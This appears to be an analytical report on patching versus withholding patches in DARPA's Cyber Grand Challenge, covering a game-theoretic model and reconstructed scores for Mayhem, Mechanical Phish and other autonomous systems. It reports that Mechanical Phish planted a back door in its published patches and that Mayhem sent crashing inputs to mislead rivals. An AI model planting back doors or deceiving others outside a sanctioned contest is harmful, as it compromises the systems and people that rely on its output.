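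Neither player can see whether the other knows about the flaw, so each has to estimate the chance. If that chance is currently b, and the opponent has a probability p of discovering the flaw in a given round, the new estimate is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)

With p at 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, the estimate reaches 41% after five rounds. Attacking raises the estimate faster, because the opponent may also copy the exploit. If the chance of copying is 0.9, the estimate after the first round is 91% with an attack, compared with 10% without one.

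Games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about the other's beliefs, the other's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Bao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both players know all the skill figures in the table, so each can work out the other's estimate exactly.

They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. To find one, they split the game in two at the moment of disclosure. Once a player has disclosed the flaw, the other should attack as soon as it has an exploit, because there is no longer a secret to protect. That leaves only the discloser with a real decision about when to attack. For the rounds before disclosure, they use dynamic programming, which breaks a long game into one-round decisions. The value of a position to player 1 is

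V(position) = max min [reward this round + expected V(next position)]

where player 1 chooses the action that gives the maximum and player 2 the one that gives the minimum. The calculation stops at a fixed last round, after which the value is zero. It took seconds for games of up to 50 rounds.

This method has a gap because Bao and colleagues don't prove that their game always has a stable pair of fixed strategies. Games in which the players move at the same time may not have one, as in rock, paper, scissors. The formula then gives the score that player 1 can guarantee, which is useful but is not an equilibrium.

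In the worked examples, the best strategy depends heavily on the players' skill. In one, player 1 has twenty times as much to lose from an attack as player 2, is much worse at copying exploits, and is faster at patching. Its best strategy is to disclose the flaw, patch, and start attacking two rounds later, while many of player 2's machines are still vulnerable. In another, player 1 is very likely to find the flaw, player 2 is unlikely to find it but excellent at copying, and both do best to patch without ever attacking. When Bao and colleagues remove the ability to copy from this second example, both players attack until the end. If they instead raise player 2's patching time from 10 rounds to 20, player 1 attacks.

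None of these examples includes a penalty for patching. In the general model, a patch prevents losses, and its only drawback is that it reveals the flaw. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the reason to withhold a patch is that patching itself loses points. Bao and colleagues add that penalty only when they adapt the model to the contest.

### What the model did with the contest's data

Bao and colleagues replaced the reward with the contest's scoring formula, treated each service as a separate game, and modeled Shellphish as one player and the other six teams together as the other. They chose Shellphish because it attacked and patched immediately, which made it easier to estimate its abilities from the public data.

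In their first experiment, they estimated the skill figures from the first 80 rounds and used them to choose Shellphish's actions in the rest of the game. Eleven services were live in that period. The simulated team did better on five and the same on the other six, raising its total from 38,599 to 40,733.

In the second, they used only the first 15 rounds to make the estimates and recalculated the score for the whole game. This gave 268,543 points, compared with the 254,452 Shellphish actually earned, and would have put the team second, 1,499 points behind Mayhem. Some of the improvement came from withdrawing patches. After a patch's first round, the simulated system had its exact availability score and could compare the continuing loss with the expected loss from attacks.

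This is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the experiment kept the other teams' actions as they were in the real game, so they could not respond to Shellphish's new strategy. The result might have been different if the six rivals had also used the model, or if they had been able to attack more unpatched Shellphish services.

The contest is also not zero-sum, because several teams can score at once without taking points from each other. Bao and colleagues therefore calculated the equilibrium for the current round only. That is awkward for patching, where a team loses points now to save them later. They had shown with their general model that players who look only one round ahead choose worse strategies.

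They also set the cost of patching to zero until the system had measured it, and they don't say whether this cost included the downtime round. If it did, the simulated system treated its first patches as having no cost, although under the rules each one lost at least 100 points. The gain over the real Shellphish could then have come mainly from undoing patches it should not have made. Never patching, a much simpler policy, did nearly as well. In Team Shellphish's own simulation, it came within 1,500 points of the model's total, although the two calculations used different methods.

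Bao and colleagues list several other limits. The model allows a player to produce an exploit and a patch at the same time, which a player with limited computing power might not be able to do. Players might also hide their abilities, for example by never attacking, so that opponents underestimate them. The model also does not update its estimates when no attack comes. If a team would notice any attack, and its opponent would attack as soon as it could, then each round without an attack suggests that the opponent has no exploit. A system in the contest could have used the same reasoning to lower its estimate of q, though only as far as its detector could be trusted.

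### Later work on the same choice

In her Carnegie Mellon doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous Computer Security Game*, Bao (2018) extended this work to games in which every player is an algorithm, such as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish. She studied both the strategies and the techniques needed to carry them out. In an interview for the university, *Overcoming the Human Bottleneck with Autonomy* (Tkacik, 2018), she thought that finding and patching flaws had already been automated, but added that "we don't have automatic strategy yet". By strategy, she meant questions such as whether to patch a flaw at all, or report it to the software's maker.

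The contest's penalty for installing a patch is unusual. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (2024), which models attack and defence on networks, assumes that developing a patch takes ten to a hundred times as many resources as applying it. On that assumption, a defender who already has a patch should nearly always install it.

Availability still limits the value of defending in more recent contests between AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 attack-and-defence games in which teams of agents earned points for breaking into the opponent's machine and for keeping their own services running. The agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities but gained initial access to the opponent's machine only 28.3% of the time. The most common result was a 200–200 draw in which neither side captured anything and both kept their services fully available.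 In those draws, an agent would have lost nothing by leaving its own machine unpatched.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that defenders had a statistically significant advantage in these games (p = 0.0193), but the advantage was no longer significant when a successful defence also had to keep the service available and stop every intrusion. The paper interprets this as an equilibrium between attack and defence. With only 23 games, however, there may have been too little data to detect a difference. The figures also count only the patches agents made, not any they had ready and chose not to use.

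## How did Mayhem and its rivals decide whether to patch?

Whether a patch helped a team's score depended on how often rivals would attack, which no team knew before the contest. ForAllSecure programmed Mayhem to estimate the risk for each service during the game. Shellphish chose a single estimate in advance, which led Mechanical Phish to patch nearly every service. The results of the other five systems give some clues to their policies.

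### How Mayhem prepared and chose patches

When Mayhem received a program, it immediately started generating regression tests, inputs it could rerun later to check that a patched program still behaved as before. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, calls these tests the baseline for the program. A patch received official scores only after it went live, so Mayhem needed its own tests to compare patches before submitting one.

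Mayhem then produced patched versions in two ways. It could harden a program by adding general protections, whether or not anyone had found a flaw in it. For example, a hardened program can store a check value next to the address it will return to at the end of a function. An overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the check value, and the program stops before using the address. Mayhem could also patch a specific bug it had found by rewriting the code at that point to add a safety check.

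Next, Mayhem replayed its tests on the patched versions to see whether they had become slower or lost any functionality. This gave it several candidates for each program. It chose whichever measured best at the time, and repeated the process as the game went on.

Brumley writes that when a patch's overhead exceeded 5%, Mayhem might have scored better by leaving the original, flawed binary in place. Later in the article he says that a patch with 5% overhead might be too dangerous to use unless the team thought someone was attacking. He presumably means overhead above 5%, since a patch with exactly 5% lost no availability under the scoring rule.

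Brumley's exception for attacks agrees with the break-even formula, because even a patch with some overhead is usually worthwhile once a rival has a working exploit. He does not say how strong the evidence of an attack had to be before Mayhem accepted the extra overhead.

### How Mayhem judged the risk of an attack

Alex Rebert, who led the ForAllSecure team, told Vamosi on the company's own podcast that the ideal strategy was "seeing one round into the future", so that a team would patch only the services that rivals were about to exploit (*Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*).

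One round is the right amount of warning. Suppose rivals will exploit a service from round 30 until the referee retires it. A system that knows this can submit its patch in round 29, so that the service is down in round 30 and protected from round 31. It loses only the 200 points of the downtime round. A system that notices the attack in round 30 and submits a patch immediately loses 100 points in that round and 200 in the next. For a perfect patch and a team with no exploit of its own, foresight therefore saves 100 points per attacked service compared with the fastest reaction. Its main advantage is over always patching, which loses 200 points on every service that nobody attacks.

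Mayhem used signs from the game to judge whether rivals were exploiting a service or soon would. Rebert mentions two. One was that Mayhem found a bug within a couple of seconds of starting its analysis. The team assumed that other systems would find such a bug too, so Mayhem would decide to patch. The other was a report from the organisers that one of Mayhem's own programs had crashed.

The speed of discovery was a sensible way to judge whether rivals would find the same bug. Team Shellphish write that every competitor used the same fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, and according to Brumley, fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs. If Mayhem's fuzzer found a bug in seconds, the six other systems running the same tool probably would too. Mayhem also had this information before any attack, and early enough in a service's life to patch the service at the first opportunity.

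But finding a bug is easier than exploiting it. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs during the final but produced exploits for only 15 services, partly because of faults in its own software, such as a leftover check that stopped it from exploiting services made of several binaries. Even so, all seven systems together exploited only 20 of the 82 services. A system that patched a service whenever it found a bug quickly would probably have patched some services that no rival could exploit. It would also have had no warning of flaws that it missed but a rival found.

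Crash reports covered some of those cases, but as Rebert acknowledged, they did not show whether the attacker had a working exploit.

ForAllSecure also tried to use this ambiguity against the other teams. Rebert thought some rivals would probably patch a program whenever it crashed. So when Mayhem could crash a service but not exploit it, the team had it send the crashing input anyway, hoping that a rival would spend time on a patch. A rival that responded would have lost 200 points on an unexploited service. Another team member told Vamosi that Mayhem always sent something, even without an exploit, to confuse rivals with extra traffic.

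It is unclear from the podcast whether the trick led any rival to patch. It could not have influenced Mechanical Phish, which patched almost everything regardless of crashes. The trick also carried some risk, because rivals received a copy of the crashing input in their traffic feeds. A system that was better at building exploits could have turned that input into a working exploit and attacked Mayhem, which was running the original version of most programs. Mayhem also relied on crash reports, so a rival could have used the same trick against it.

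Neither Brumley nor Rebert gives a formula or says how Mayhem weighed a fast discovery against a crash or a patch's overhead. Rebert was speaking from memory and could not recall how many programs rivals had exploited, only that it was fewer than half. His account shows what information Mayhem used, but not in enough detail to reconstruct any particular decision.

### Patches withheld and patches never made

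By Team Shellphish's count, ForAllSecure's Mayhem patched only 10 binaries in the contest. A service could contain several binaries, so these belonged to at most 10 services. Mayhem therefore left at least 72 of the 82 services unpatched, though it did not necessarily withhold a patch for each one.

A fault stopped Mayhem from submitting anything after around the middle of the game, so it made no real decision about whether to patch services that appeared later. If services arrived at an even pace, at least half of them (41) had appeared by round 49, when Mayhem captured what Team Shellphish describe as its last flag (proof of a successful exploit). On that assumption, Mayhem patched fewer than a quarter of the services it had a chance to consider.

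Mayhem probably had a patch for most of the remaining 30 or so and held it back, though for some it may have had no patch that worked. Hardening does not require a known flaw, and Mechanical Phish, which relied on hardening, produced a patch for all but four services. Neither Brumley nor Rebert says how many finished patches Mayhem held back.

Withholding a hardened version of a program with no known flaw is also a different decision from withholding the fix for a flaw that Mayhem had found. Mayhem knew of some flaws, because it had exploited ten services by round 49. It also patched ten binaries, but Team Shellphish's totals do not show whether these were the same services. Mayhem's reliance on the speed of its own discoveries would have pushed it toward patching the services it could exploit.

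### How Mechanical Phish prepared its patches

Mechanical Phish could patch a program without knowing anything about its flaws. Its builders had planned patches for specific flaws but never fully implemented them, because they were short of people and worried about replacing the same program too many times. They relied on general protections instead. One encrypted the return address that an overflow typically overwrites. Another stopped a program from sending out any four consecutive bytes of the organisers' secret data, which was meant to defeat exploits that leak this data, whatever the underlying flaw.

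Mechanical Phish's builders left some code unprotected because of the scoring rule. The system did not encrypt a function's return address if more than five other functions called it. The builders assumed that such a function was a standard utility and unlikely to contain bugs, and said that even if it did, protecting it would usually reduce performance too much. A patched service could therefore still contain a flaw in a function they had chosen not to protect.

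They also worked to reduce the penalty for overhead. Most of the contest's programs ran slower than necessary because the organisers had compiled them without the usual optimisations. Mechanical Phish removed redundant instructions while patching, and Team Shellphish write that its patches often had no overhead. A patch with no overhead loses points only in the downtime round, so it has the lowest possible break-even exploit rate.

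For each program, Mechanical Phish tried to make three versions with the same protections:

- The detouring version kept the original code and inserted jumps to the new code. It was the slowest and the least likely to break.
- The reassembled version converted the program back into assembly language, added the protections and rebuilt it. It was faster but slightly less reliable.
- The optimised version was a reassembled program with the redundant instructions removed. It was the fastest and the most likely to break.

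It submitted the optimised version if it had one, then the reassembled version, and the detouring version only as a last resort. Before submitting, it checked only that the program did not crash on a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or some blank lines. Mayhem's regression tests were more thorough.

This ranking put speed ahead of reliability, although a broken program scores zero and a slow one usually still scores something. Speed would have been the only difference that mattered if all the patches had worked, as nearly all did in testing, but in the final Mechanical Phish withdrew ten patches for breaking the program and seven for being too slow. Team Shellphish do not say which versions the ten broken patches were.

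### Mechanical Phish's rule for submitting a patch

A component called Scriba decided which patches and exploits to submit, and when. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes Scriba and the component that scheduled analysis jobs as parts of the system's brain. For patches, Scriba followed a short, human-written rule.

If the referee released a service in round 20, Mechanical Phish checked in round 21 whether it had an exploit ready. If not, it submitted a patch immediately, so the service was down in round 22 and the patch went live in round 23. If it had an exploit, it waited until round 22 to submit the patch, which gave the exploit a round to run against the other teams. Once the patch was live, Mechanical Phish checked the organisers' measurements. If they fell below the limit, which Team Shellphish call a "guesstimated" 85%, it restored the original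 binary and never patched that service again.

Mechanical Phish may have missed an opportunity by restoring the original. It had already made several patched versions but used only one. If an optimised version broke, it could have submitted the more reliable detouring version with no extra downtime, since either replacement takes the service down for a round. That might not have been worthwhile, because the detouring version was slower and another service was sometimes to blame for the slowdown.

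In practice, Mechanical Phish did not always keep to one patch per service. It sometimes submitted a patch without detecting that a new round had started, then submitted a different one, which took the service down again. Team Shellphish count 107 submissions in total. Mechanical Phish patched 78 services and withdrew the patches for 17, which would account for 95 submissions if the total includes restored originals. In that case, about a dozen of the 107 probably resulted from this fault.

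### Where the always-patch policy came from

According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Team Shellphish was undecided between always patching and patching a service only once Mechanical Phish had its own exploit for it. They call the second policy "patch-if-exploited", while Team Shellphish calls it "patch after attacking". It does not involve detecting attacks by rivals. The reasoning is similar to Rebert's argument about bugs that Mayhem found quickly, but it applies a stricter test by using a finished exploit as the evidence.

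"A few hours from the beginning of the competition", the team chose to patch everything, partly because their patches seemed effective with little overhead. That timing can only be loosely true, because they must have decided by the time DARPA cut off access to the machines at 3 p.m. on 3 August, 18 hours before the first round. Slides from Team Shellphish's conference talk suggest that they were still changing the system late on the night of 2 August.

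They chose this policy because they expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services. Team Shellphish later attributed that figure to "fast-and-loose calculations" based on the qualifier and DARPA's practice programs.

The qualifier was a poor guide to the final, partly because a crash is easier to produce than an exploit. The 70% figure also combined the results of all 28 entrants, whereas each finalist faced only six rivals, although these were among the strongest of the original field. An early version of Mechanical Phish had crashed 42 of about 130 programs on its own, roughly a third. Shellphish could use the practice programs to learn only about its own system, and DARPA had provided them as samples, so they may not have been typical of the final.

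Mechanical Phish also had no way to correct the figure during the game, although the organisers' reports on its exploits gave it some relevant evidence. By round 49, it had exploited only six services, at most about one in seven of those released by then if they arrived at an even pace. If it had used its own success rate as a rough estimate of its rivals', it would have concluded that 70% was much too high. Software faults kept its own rate down, so the estimate would have been biased, but it would still have been closer to the true figure of 24%.

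Attacks were generally hard to recognise, and a bug would have made it even harder for Mechanical Phish to wait for signs of one before patching. The system tried to download all the recorded traffic every minute and soon ran out of time to do so, so it analysed traffic only in the first 15 rounds. For the rest of the game, it would have had to rely on crash signals.

### What is known about Xandra

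*Xandra*, a paper by the system's builders, reports in its abstract that the system ranked first for security, second for availability and fourth for evaluation in the final. GrammaTech says in a press release that Xandra ran on 2,400 processor cores, with 210 fuzzing units feeding a separate group of programs that analysed binaries, generated patches and rewrote code "to repair and protect binaries". The phrase suggests that Xandra, like Mayhem, combined fixes for specific flaws with general hardening. None of this shows when Xandra chose to submit a patch.

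Over the whole game, rivals exploited 14 of Xandra's services and 12 of Mechanical Phish's, but Xandra's services spent fewer rounds under successful attack, 61 compared with 68. Team Shellphish infer that Xandra could probably recognise attacks and patched only when it detected one, and that its patches were probably better.

The second-place finish for availability fits this theory. If the ranking counted downtime, a system that patched every service would have lost about one round in 17, so a system near the top probably patched selectively or had unusually efficient patches. The length of the attacks fits less well. Rivals exploited each of the 14 services for an average of 4.4 rounds, but a system that recognised every attack immediately and responded with a working patch would have been exposed for only one or two. Xandra may have noticed some attacks late or not at all, or some of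 its patches may have failed. It may also have patched early, whether or not there was an attack, in which case fast rivals could still have exploited many of its services, but only briefly.

### What the results suggest about the other systems

Team Shellphish's count of successful attacks covers all seven teams. These are the figures for the first 49 rounds, before Mayhem's failure had much effect:

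| System | Services that rivals exploited | Rounds of successful attack, all services | Average rounds per exploited service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xandra | 7 | 27 | 3.9 |
| Mechanical Phish | 7 | 29 | 4.1 |
| Rubeus | 6 | 32 | 5.3 |
| Galactica | 9 | 61 | 6.8 |
| Crspy | 9 | 66 | 7.3 |
| Mayhem | 7 | 54 | 7.7 |
| Jima | 9 | 108 | 12.0 |

The third column must be counting each service once per round, no matter how many rivals exploited it. Team Shellphish describe its figures as flags lost, but they add up to 796 for the whole game, while the teams captured 1,692 flags.

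A long average suggests that a system did not patch under attack or that its patches did not work, but we can't tell which from the average alone. Jima's average was 12 rounds, and a service lasted about 17 rounds on average, so once a rival had an exploit, it usually kept working for much of the service's remaining life. Jima's two developers may not have had time to build a strong defence.

Mayhem's average of 7.7 rounds shows the limits of how it judged risk. The average would have been far lower if Mayhem had recognised attacks quickly and patched in response. It either missed some attacks or decided that some patches were not worth the loss. Its problems may also have started slightly before round 49.

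Galactica made 108 submissions, the most of any team and one more than Mechanical Phish. That is more than one for each of the 82 services, so Galactica is very unlikely to have patched only occasionally. It may have patched nearly every service once or replaced fewer programs several times. It averaged 6.8 rounds, so frequent patching did not protect it as well as it protected Mechanical Phish.

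Rubeus had the fewest exploited services in this period, six, and kept attacks shorter than Galactica or Crspy did. Good patches, early patches or luck could explain this, and with so few services, a difference of one or two means little. Crspy's figures are close to Mayhem's and are consistent with almost any patching policy.

Instead of making its own patch, a system could install a network filter or submit a rival's published patch. According to Price and colleagues, the few filters that teams used were very simple and ended any connection containing data that looked like a reference to the organisers' secret memory. The organisers had expected teams to rely on filters for much more of their defence.

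Copying a rival's patch would have saved a system the work of making its own, but the system had to trust that the rival had not put a back door in it. Mechanical Phish did add a back door to its patches, so that it could get into systems that copied them. Members of ForAllSecure competed in a contest for humans the day after the Cyber Grand Challenge. One of them told Vamosi, in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, that his team copied Mayhem's patches because they had built Mayhem and knew it would not add a back door.

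### Which choices the machines made

People made some of every system's decisions before the game, because no one could intervene once it started. In 2017, Bao and colleagues, who included builders of both Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, wrote that strategy development in this field "is done manually, and is a bottleneck in practice".

Shellphish decided whether to patch before the game. During it, Mechanical Phish chose among its patched versions by a fixed ranking and decided whether to wait one round and whether to withdraw a patch. ForAllSecure chose which signs Mayhem would use, but the decision to patch a particular service depended on what Mayhem observed during the game.

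The difference between Mayhem and Mechanical Phish would have been clearer against stronger opponents. If rivals had exploited 60 services instead of 20, Mayhem would probably have seen more crashes and patched more programs, while Mechanical Phish would have patched about the same 78 services at about the same times.

The table summarises each system's policy. "Run time" means the machine made the choice during the game, and "fixed" means people made it beforehand.

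| System | What triggered a patch | Use of feedback | Estimate of opponents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | A judgement that an attack was under way or likely, weighed against overhead (run time) | Its own tests before submission; crash reports during play (run time) | Based on how fast it found a bug and on crashes (run time, using signs that people chose) | Brumley; Vamosi |
| Mechanical Phish | The service's second round, or the third if it had an exploit (fixed) | Official scores; patch withdrawn below 85% (scores read at run time, limit fixed) | About 70% of services exploited (fixed) | Team Shellphish; Shoshitaishvili and colleagues |
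| Xandra | Possibly a detected attack (run time, if so) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Inference by Team Shellphish |
| Galactica | Uncertain, but it made 108 submissions | Uncertain | Uncertain | Counts by Team Shellphish |
| Rubeus, Crspy and Jima | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Counts by Team Shellphish |

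## Did withholding patches raise scores?

Mayhem patched about ten programs and won the contest, while Mechanical Phish patched 78 of the 82 services and finished 15,590 points behind. The table gives the final scores, along with counts of successful attacks from Team Shellphish. A flag in the table is one successful attack on one rival's copy of a service in one round.

| System | Final score | Flags it captured | Services it exploited | Its own services that rivals exploited | Rounds of successful attack on them |
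|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 | 87 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 189 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 | 127 |

DARPA (2016) confirmed the winners of the $2 million and $1 million prizes the morning after the contest. Mechanical Phish had narrowly beaten Rubeus for the $750,000 third prize, and DARPA did not verify that result until 7 August.

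The last two columns are the best evidence in favour of patching. Rivals exploited fewer of Mechanical Phish's services than of any other system's, and they did so in 68 rounds, compared with 160 for Mayhem. Mechanical Phish also captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem. It still lost by a wide margin, so it must have lost many points on availability.

A team that had no exploits, but whose services all ran perfectly and were never exploited, would have earned 284,400 points, more than any of the seven systems scored. That total is 200 points for each of the 1,422 service-rounds in the round-by-round data, where a service-round is one service live for one round.

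### The score for doing nothing

Two calculations estimate what a team would have earned by connecting, running the original binaries and doing nothing else. One is by the pseudonymous analyst who compiled the round-by-round scores from DARPA's data. The analyst gave the team 200 points per round for each live service, or 100 if any system exploited a rival's copy of it that round, for a total of 258,500.

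Team Shellphish did a similar calculation for what they called "Team NOP", after a processor instruction that does nothing, and got 255,678 points. They assumed that once an exploit had worked against any team, it would hit Team NOP in every later round until the referee retired the service. The analyst counted only the rounds in which an exploit succeeded against at least one team. This probably explains most of the 2,822-point difference, which equals about 28 more exploited service-rounds. The Shellphish figure also isn't a multiple of 100, so it probably includes the small availability losses that even original binaries suffered.

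Either score would have come third, 4,048 or 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, and won $750,000.

Both calculations could overestimate the imaginary team's score. If a system built an exploit only after its rivals had patched, the exploit would have failed or the system might never have launched it, but it would still have worked against a team running the original binary. Team Shellphish thought this was rare, because Mayhem patched so little that there was nearly always an unpatched target.

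The calculations also assume that the other teams would have played as they did. Attacking carried no penalty, so rivals had little reason to hold back, and a do-nothing team would probably not have provoked many more attacks. But its place in the ranking is less certain than its score. If it had replaced Mechanical Phish, the six other systems would not have faced the exploits behind Mechanical Phish's 402 flags, and they would have scored more too.

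### Mayhem's breakdown as a natural experiment

Mayhem, which failed partway through the game, is a real team that can be compared with these imaginary ones. In a mailing-list post titled *CGC Wrapup Video*, Nighswander (2017) jokes about being biased toward Mayhem and says the system began degrading around round 30. Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last flag to round 49. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that Mayhem led for most of the contest and crashed more than halfway through.

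Adding up the round-by-round scores shows when Mayhem built its lead over the 258,500 baseline:

| Up to and including round | Mayhem | Do-nothing baseline | Mayhem's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17,508 | 17,600 | −92 |
| 14 | 41,720 | 37,700 | 4,020 |
| 22 | 66,702 | 57,000 | 9,702 |
| 39 | 116,327 | 104,400 | 11,927 |
| 95 | 270,042 | 258,500 | 11,542 |

Mayhem earned almost all of its lead between rounds 7 and 26. After round 37, it never beat the baseline in any round. It lost 385 points of its lead over the last 56 rounds, including 100 each in rounds 49 and 95.

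From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem's score matched the baseline in every round, which is good evidence that the analyst's method was sound. Hidden exploits are also less of a problem in the second half of the game, when Mayhem ran original binaries on nearly all its services. An exploit that worked only on the original would have succeeded against Mayhem and appeared in the data, so any undercounting must be mostly in the first half.

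The next table covers the last 47 rounds (49 to 95), when Mayhem did almost nothing. The attack figures are Team Shellphish's totals for the whole game minus those for the first 49 rounds.

| System | Points, rounds 49–95 | Compared with doing nothing | Flags captured | Rounds of successful attack on its services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xandra | 129,451 | +1,251 | 148 | 34 |
| Mayhem | 127,828 | −372 | 2 | 106 |
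| Rubeus | 126,063 | −2,137 | 111 | 55 |
| Jima | 125,760 | −2,440 | 2 | 81 |
| Mechanical Phish | 125,624 | −2,576 | 196 | 39 |
| Galactica | 125,468 | −2,732 | 333 | 43 |
| Crspy | 115,554 | −12,646 | 109 | 61 |

Mayhem had stopped playing, yet it scored more than five of the six systems that were still active. Rivals exploited Mayhem in 106 of the roughly 108 service-rounds in which any system was exploited. Galactica captured 333 flags to Mayhem's two and was successfully attacked in fewer than half as many rounds, yet it scored 2,360 fewer points.

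Only Xandra outscored Mayhem while Mayhem was idle, by 1,623 points. Xandra's 148 flags were worth about 17 or 33 points each, so they earned it between 2,500 and 4,900 points. Without them, Xandra would have scored less than Mayhem, even though it had the best defence in the contest during this period.

This is the strongest evidence that withholding patches raised scores, because it comes from scores real teams earned against each other. But it shows only that doing nothing raised scores in the second half, when attacks were less common. Rivals' exploits succeeded in about 21% of service-rounds before round 49 and 16% afterwards.

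### How much of Mayhem's lead came from withholding?

Mayhem's own exploits and its few patches both contributed to its 11,542-point lead over the baseline. Its 187 flags were worth between 3,100 and 6,200 points. Mayhem suffered 160 exploited service-rounds, while the baseline team would have suffered 259, which saved Mayhem another 9,900 points. These gains exceed the lead by 1,500 to 4,600 points, a difference that must reflect downtime, overhead and measurement noise.

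Some of the 9,900 points came from Mayhem's exploits rather than its patches. The baseline counts attacks by all seven systems, including Mayhem's attacks on its rivals, which could never have hit Mayhem. If Mayhem was the only system exploiting a service in some round, the imaginary team lost 100 points and Mayhem lost none. DARPA's records list Mayhem as the first to exploit two early services, CROMU_00096 and CROMU_00097, so there may have been many such rounds, but the totals don't show how many.

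Mayhem did not withhold every patch, since it patched at least two services that it had also exploited, CROMU_00055 and CROMU_00097. Both went down in round 4, along with a third, and Mayhem scored 2,242 points that round, 358 below the baseline. The patches it submitted may well have gained at least as many points as they lost.

Comparing Mayhem with Mechanical Phish gives a better idea of how much Mayhem gained by patching so few services. If each of Mayhem's ten replacements took a 200-point service down for a round, it lost about 2,000 points to downtime. Team Shellphish estimate that Mechanical Phish lost around 17,000. That difference of about 15,000 points is close to the 15,590-point gap between their final scores.

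That match is partly a coincidence, because the two systems differed in other ways. Mechanical Phish gained more from flags and lost less to attacks, but it lost many points to slow or broken patches.

### Shellphish's recalculations

Team Shellphish recalculated Mechanical Phish's score under two other patching policies.

To estimate the score without any patching, they assumed that whenever any system launched an exploit against any team, the exploit would also have hit Mechanical Phish, in that round and every later round of the service's life. They kept the points from Mechanical Phish's own exploits. The estimated score was 267,065, which is 12,613 points more than Mechanical Phish actually earned and enough for second place. They wrote that patching at all had cost the team $250,000.

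For patching after attacking, they delayed each patch until Mechanical Phish had launched its exploit against the service. For the remaining patches, they used the availability scores the organisers had reported during the game. This gave a score of 271,506, enough for first place and another $1 million. They write that the winning margin would have been over 1,500 points, but the margin from their figures is 1,464.

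That margin is too small to be confident about. The recalculation changes only Mechanical Phish's score, and Mayhem would probably have captured more flags if Mechanical Phish had left more services unpatched. At 33 points each, 44 extra flags would have kept Mayhem in first place. However, Mayhem had few opportunities to gain that many. Of the 20 services that were exploited, Mechanical Phish exploited 15 and Mayhem 11, so Mayhem exploited at most five that Mechanical Phish did not. Mechanical Phish would have patched the others Mayhem exploited at some point, though perhaps after several rounds of attacks.

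The never-patching result is more robust, because its lead over Xandra was 5,029 points. Team Shellphish do not say whether they excluded Mechanical Phish's own exploits when they counted attacks on its unpatched services. If they included them, the hypothetical score is too low, because Mechanical Phish would not have attacked itself.

Another reason for caution is that the team chose these alternatives after seeing the results. Patching after attacking did well partly because Mechanical Phish was good at finding the same flaws as its rivals, which the team could not have been sure of beforehand.

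### Why Mechanical Phish's patches lost so much

Downtime accounts for only about half of the points Mechanical Phish lost on availability. With no downtime or loss of availability, it would have scored about 289,000, or 34,500 more than it did. That total is the 284,400 points of a perfectly running team, minus 6,800 for the 68 exploited service-rounds, plus about 11,400 from its own exploits (the difference between Team Shellphish's scores for never patching and for Team NOP). Downtime accounts for 17,000 of the 34,500. The other 17,500 must have come mostly from slow and broken patches, including the 17 it withdrew, and from interference between services.

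Mechanical Phish suffered 191 fewer exploited service-rounds than the do-nothing baseline, a difference worth about 19,000 points. Some of that difference was not due to patching, since no system could attack itself. By preventing attacks, the patches therefore saved at most about 19,000 points and lost perhaps 34,000, although a little of that loss was noise that also affected unpatched services.

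The first large loss came in round 2. According to DARPA's records, Mechanical Phish took nine services down at once and scored 850 points, when doing nothing would have earned 2,600. The scoring rule gives exactly 850 if rivals exploited two of its five remaining services. The three secure services would have earned 600 points in total, one exploited service 100, and the other 150, because Mechanical Phish was using its own exploit against three rivals there.

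Even so, Mechanical Phish recovered quickly and was 4,308 points ahead of the do-nothing baseline by the end of round 24. Some of this lead came from its exploits, but it had also already taken the score losses from its first patches and was benefiting from their protection. That protection was very valuable because rivals exploited five to seven of the 15 live services in every round between rounds 9 and 23.

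Mechanical Phish's lead over the baseline had shrunk to 2,669 points by round 39. The system then lost 4,892 points relative to the baseline in three rounds, when one patch appeared to slow down all its other services and it restored the original binaries. DARPA's record of one of those rounds shows Mechanical Phish replacing seven services at once. It finished 4,048 points behind the baseline, so it would have ended slightly ahead without those three rounds.

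### Would better patches have changed the answer?

The organisers argue for patching only in response to an attack because, by their count, 20 of the 82 services were exploited. Chris Eagle (2017), one of the organisers, adds that at least five of those 20 had flaws their authors had not intended. He also writes that most of the flaws the systems found were stack overflows, the kind that Mechanical Phish's encrypted return addresses were meant to guard against.

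Never patching looks better than it was because so few services were exploited. Once rivals could exploit a service, they usually kept exploiting it. The 259 exploited service-rounds average about 13 for each of the 20 exploited services, and patching everything with perfect patches starts to beat never patching at about eight rounds per service.

The same data give a rough score for three policies, for a team with no exploits and patches that always work and use no extra resources:

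| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Never patch | 258,500 |
| Patch every service as early as possible | 266,000 to 268,000 |
| Patch a service after its first exploited round | 278,400 |

Patching every service would have lost 16,400 points to downtime, plus up to 2,000 if rivals exploited some services before the patches went live. Patching each service only after it was exploited would have lost 6,000 points, 300 for each of the 20 exploited services. A system that could do this perfectly would have beaten Mayhem without capturing any flags.

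This supports the organisers' view and undermines the idea that patches were worthless under the scoring rule. Withholding every patch would have scored higher than Mechanical Phish's actual strategy, but a system with reliable patches could have scored higher still by patching everything. The best policy was to withhold patches from the 62 services that nobody exploited and patch the other 20, though no system could identify those 20 in advance.

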